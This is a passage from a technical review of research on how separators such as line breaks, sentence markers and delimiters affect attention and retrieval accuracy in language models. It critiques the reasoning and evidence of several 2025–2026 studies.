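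The other task is dictionary lookup, where the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to give the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B scored anywhere from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. To find out why, the researchers compared line breaks with spaces and gave each key an "attention score". Line breaks raised the right key's score by 25%, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that a good separator directs attention toward the relevant part of the prompt.

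However, the scores come from feature ablation, not attention weights. Feature ablation removes or replaces a piece of the input and measures how much the output changes, so the result shows that the output depended more on the right key when line breaks separated the entries. That is almost certain to happen if accuracy improves, because a model can't reliably look up the right value without using the right key. The score would rise whether the line break absorbed surplus attention, labelled the entries, stored them, or made the text easier to recognise as a list.

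Replacing another separator with a space can also change the tokens that make up the keys, because many tokenizers merge a space with the word after it. A key in the list might then no longer match the same key in the question, which would make lookup harder for a reason unrelated to the separator's own vector.

The study didn't intervene on attention. A direct test would copy the attention weights from a prompt with a good separator into the same prompt with a bad one, using two separators that can be swapped without changing any other tokens. If the bad separator lowers accuracy by changing attention, accuracy should recover.

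### Line breaks in long lists of numbers

The number of tokens stays the same in Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SepSeq*, a study by a different group from the one that described massive activations. They gave models lists of up to 512 numbers, separated by spaces or commas, and replaced every 16th separator with a line break. Average accuracy over nine models and ten tasks rose from 51.6% to 69.9%, a relative gain of 35.6%. (One of the paper's tables gives the second average as 68.9%, but its rows average 69.9%.)

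The gains differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Ordinary list | With line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Find the last 1 in a list of 0s and 1s | 38.8% | 86.6% |
| Count the 1s in such a list | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Find the largest whole number | 75.3% | 92.4% |
| Answer questions about weather records | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| Answer questions about share prices | 13.2% | 27.4% |
| Answer multiple-choice questions about a list | 36.3% | 36.7% |
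| Count the numbers in a string of letters and digits | 81.6% | 81.7% |

The answer is a position or a count in all six of the study's artificial tasks, including the first three in the table. Rows of equal length make both easier to work out. With 16 numbers per row, the fifth number in the fourth row is number 3 × 16 + 5 = 53 in the list. A model could use this shortcut without attending to the numbers any differently.

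The shortcut probably explains only part of the improvement. In another test, the models wrote a program that did the counting and computed the answer. Line breaks still raised accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5%, compared with a rise from 53.3% to 70.4% without programs. They reduced errors by 26% with programs and 37% without.

A model that writes a program still has to copy the list into it, which is difficult when the list is long. One version of Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly copied all lists of up to 256 numbers but only 14% of lists with 257 to 512. Line breaks may help a model keep its place while copying.

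The exact symbol mattered little on the artificial tasks, where three kinds of line ending and a backslash all scored between 79.8% and 82.8%. On the more realistic tasks, the ordinary line break reached 49.9% and the backslash 45.2%. Row lengths of 8, 16 and 32 worked about equally well. Regular marks therefore seem to help even when they aren't line breaks, but gains appeared only in models with at least 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-0.6B did worse with line breaks than without them.

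### Why a stronger sink doesn't make attention local

Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to a change in attention. They assume that a line break draws more attention than the space it replaces, and prove that a number after the line break then attends less to every number before it. They take this to mean that the model focuses on the current row.

The proof rests on the softmax denominator. Let Z be the denominator for token i in the ordinary list, and let z_space and z_break be the logits of the old and new separators. If all other logits stay the same, the weight on any other token j changes by the factor

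A′ᵢⱼ / Aᵢⱼ = Z / (Z + exp(z_break) − exp(z_space))

The factor is below one if the line break has the higher logit, so the theorem is correct under its assumptions. But the right-hand side doesn't depend on j, so the factor is the same for numbers in the previous row and in the current row. This is the earlier result that a separator leaves the ratios between other tokens unchanged.

Suppose a token can attend to four numbers in the previous row and four in its own, all with a logit of 1. The separator has a logit of 0 if it is a space and 3 if it is a line break:

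| Attention goes to | With a space | With a line break |
|---|---|---|
| Four numbers in the previous row | 0.478 | 0.260 |
| Four numbers in the current row | 0.478 | 0.260 |
| Separator | 0.044 | 0.480 |

Attention to the previous row falls by almost half, as the theorem implies, but so does attention to the current row. The head attends less to all the numbers and doesn't favor the current row any more than before.

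This is exactly what happens in the first layer, where a number's query and key depend only on its own embedding and position. Replacing a space with a line break changes neither. In later layers the other logits can change, so the theorem's assumptions no longer hold and its guarantee no longer applies.

The attention measurements don't show whether line breaks focus attention locally or only scale it uniformly. Sun and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, ten random lists of 20 digits, with a line break after every eighth digit. The line breaks received more attention than the spaces had, and attention to earlier rows fell. Uniform scaling predicts both results. A smaller fall in attention within rows than between them would be evidence of local focus. The paper's attention map of one example does look more local, so the line breaks may well have an effect that the theorem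 doesn't describe.

Line breaks could affect what is retrieved through several mechanisms. After the first layer, the numbers have received information from the line breaks, which can alter the numbers' queries and keys. If this information differs between rows, a later head can use it to match numbers in the same row. Identical line breaks start with the same embedding, so the difference would have to come from their positions or from what each line break has gathered about its own row.

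Position could also matter indirectly. The distances between the numbers don't change, but a head that finds the most recent line break can determine how far into the row a number is. A model that has learned to read tables or code may already have such heads.

Attention could also become more local overall without any individual head becoming more local, if line breaks mainly draw attention from heads that attend across the whole list. Heads that attend to nearby tokens would then contribute a larger share of the layer's output. Or the line breaks may store information. If each one held the count for its row, the model could add up 32 counts at a later token instead of attending to 512 digits.

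An experiment could isolate the effect of the sink by keeping the spaces and adding a constant to the attention logit of every 16th one. If a strong sink is enough to produce the gain seen with line breaks, accuracy should rise by about the same amount.

### Markers at the ends of sentences

Adding separators to a prompt can help even though prose already has them between sentences. *Think in Sentences* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2026) adds the marker `<seg>` after every sentence of a prompt. The prompt included worked examples with the same markers, so the models also wrote them in their answers. The results were best on DROP, where the model has to combine facts from a passage.

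| Model | DROP, no markers | DROP, markers | GSM8K, no markers | GSM8K, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 38.1% | 50.6% | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 53.2% | 75.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.7% | 60.4% | 90.1% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.1% | 79.1% | 95.0% | 95.3% |

Unlike these markers, the comma insertions described earlier didn't improve predictions in GPT-2 or OPT-1.3B. The models tested with the markers are much larger, and the examples showed how the markers work.

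The same number of markers helped only modestly when placed at random. Of the fixed intervals, 32 to 64 tokens worked best, which is about the length of a typical sentence in these tests. Markers every four or eight tokens made results worse.

The choice of marker also mattered. Of those Liu and colleagues tried, only "####" and words in angle brackets beat the unmarked prompt on all three datasets in that comparison. Plain words such as "and" often made results worse, and full stops and line breaks had mixed effects. So a line break works well between examples but is unreliable as an extra marker between sentences. They suggest that a marker should have no other meaning, but a line break already has several uses.

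A fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues makes it less clear that sentence boundaries are what matters. They trained Llama-3-8B either normally, with sentence markers, or with ten "pause" tokens that mark no boundary. On DROP, the normally trained model scored 48.5%, the one with sentence markers 54.3%, and the one with pause tokens 56.0%, so extra tokens alone can produce as large a gain. But the two kinds of token had different effects on MMLU, where sentence markers raised the score from 59.0% to 60.1% and pause tokens lowered it to 56.1%.

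The model trained with markers did worse when the prompt left them out. Its DROP score fell from 54.3% to 50.9%, and its GSM8K score fell from 74.9% to 71.4%, slightly below that of the normally trained model. This is consistent with the markers helping the model read the prompt, but it could also be because models often do worse on prompts that differ from their training data.

Liu and colleagues believe that the markers help with step-by-step reasoning. On MMLU, their marker-trained model scored 1.1 points higher than the normally trained one when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.7 points lower when it answered immediately. But the large gains on DROP came without written reasoning, so the markers must help in some other way there. They may help the model find facts in the passage, or they may just help it stop writing in the right place, which would matter because the scoring accepted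 only exact answers.

In both Llama and Qwen models, the markers received heavy attention. On GSM8K, the last token of a sentence attended to them more than to ordinary tokens or punctuation. Liu and colleagues call the markers structural anchors, but heavy attention alone doesn't show which role they play. Liu and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

### Separators inside the text to be copied

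Retrieval can also fail because of separators within the keys and values. In *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of key-value pairs and asked for the value paired with a given key. Each key and value was a random string of digits and letters in five groups joined by hyphens. When they replaced the hyphens with ampersands, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's accuracy, averaged over the positions of the correct pair, fell from 81.0% to 10.2%.

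This drop is larger than most of those in the study of example separators, but it is weaker evidence about hubs. The model has to match these characters in the key and reproduce them in the answer, so an unfamiliar string could cause errors even if tokens attended to the ampersands only to match and copy them. The chat model may also have treated the strings as something it shouldn't answer, since it refused in some conditions with longer strings.

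Token count is another possible cause. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was lower with delimiters that split the identifiers into many more tokens. The correlation between token count and accuracy was −0.82, so a linear fit would account for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. Longer strings give the model more chances to make a mistake. If it copied each token correctly 99% of the time, it would get a 20-token identifier right 82% of the time and a 40-token one 67%.

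Token count can't explain everything. LLaMA-2 encodes many of these symbols as one token each, so swapping them doesn't change the total, but the model's accuracy still varied. Extra tokens can even help, as the sentence markers did. To test whether familiarity was the reason, Chen and colleagues filled prompts with either the most or the least frequent tokens in a model's fine-tuning data, and found no clear relationship between frequency and accuracy.

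Their own explanation is that good formats lead the model to spread its attention evenly over the prompt. They measure this with the score

1 − 2 · |μ − 0.5|

where μ is the average position that the final token attends to in the last layer, with 0 for the start of the prompt and 1 for the end. They then choose the delimiter with the highest score for each model and put it between the words in half of the sentences. This improved accuracy on questions where one of ten documents contained the answer, by nearly 30% in LLaMA-2-7B.

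The score doesn't measure evenness, because attention split equally between the first and last tokens gives a μ of 0.5 and a perfect score of 1. It may mostly measure the attention sink at the start. If the first token receives a share p and the rest is spread evenly, μ is (1 − p)/2 and the score is 1 − p. The method would then favour formats in which the last layer attends least to the first token, perhaps because fewer of its heads are dormant. That could be a sensible way to choose a format, though not for the reason Chen and colleagues give.

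### When a separator gets in the way

A separator can also harm retrieval by attracting attention meant for another token. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a transformer with hand-set weights. The paper studies cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step. A rule determines each cell's next state from the current states of a few neighbours, and the model has to infer that rule from the text.

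In the simplest case, the grid is a single row, and the text lists its cells' states at each time step, with a separator after each step. To predict a cell's state, the first attention layer fetches the states of its neighbours in the previous step. The second layer finds earlier cells whose neighbours had the same states, and predicts from what those cells became.

The first layer finds the neighbours by their addresses, which consist of a time step and a place in the row. Every token, including the separator, predicts the cell one place to its right. The separator predicts the first cell of the next step. Because the row wraps around, the place to the left of the first cell is the last one, so the separator gets the last cell's address. With 16 cells in a row, the separator after step 3 has the address "step 4, cell 16", the same address as the real cell 16 of step 4, which comes 16 tokens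 later.

This address lets the separator's query retrieve the correct neighbours for its prediction, but it also makes the separator's key match queries meant for a cell. At step 5, a query for cell 16 of step 4 matches the keys of that cell and the separator equally well, so each receives half of the attention. The separator carries no cell state, so the retrieved state is half its correct value. When the rule is deterministic, the proof that the model predicts correctly requires an error of less than 1/(2k + 2) in each retrieved state, where k is the number of neighbours. With three neighbours, the error must be below one-eighth, but the separator would cause an error of one-half.

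The solution is to lower the separator's attention logit by a fixed amount:

zⱼ′ = zⱼ − Γsⱼ

where sⱼ is 1 for separators and 0 for all other tokens. If Γ is large enough to put the separator 10 below the real cell, the separator gets only about 0.005% as much attention. This penalty has the same form as the bonus that creates an attention sink in a language model, with the opposite sign. The penalty affects only the separator's key, so its query still works.

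The second layer needs a similar penalty. The separator has also retrieved its neighbours, so its key can look like an earlier example of the rule even though the separator has no outcome to copy. Kazemian and colleagues illustrate the effect of unsuitable keys using the cells of the first time step, which have no previous step to depend on. In their example, eight of these cells look like matches and only one other cell is a true match, so without a penalty the model gives the wrong state a probability of 8/9. They conclude that a separator can validly serve as a query but not as a key.

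Two-layer transformers trained on the task predicted deterministic rules they had never seen with at least 99.99% accuracy. Blocking attention to the cells the construction relies on lowered accuracy, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. This supports the account of how the models fetch and match neighbours, but it doesn't test the penalty on separators. A trained model could avoid the clash in another way, because its query and key matrices can use different parts of the separator's vector, giving the separator one address for searching and another for being found.
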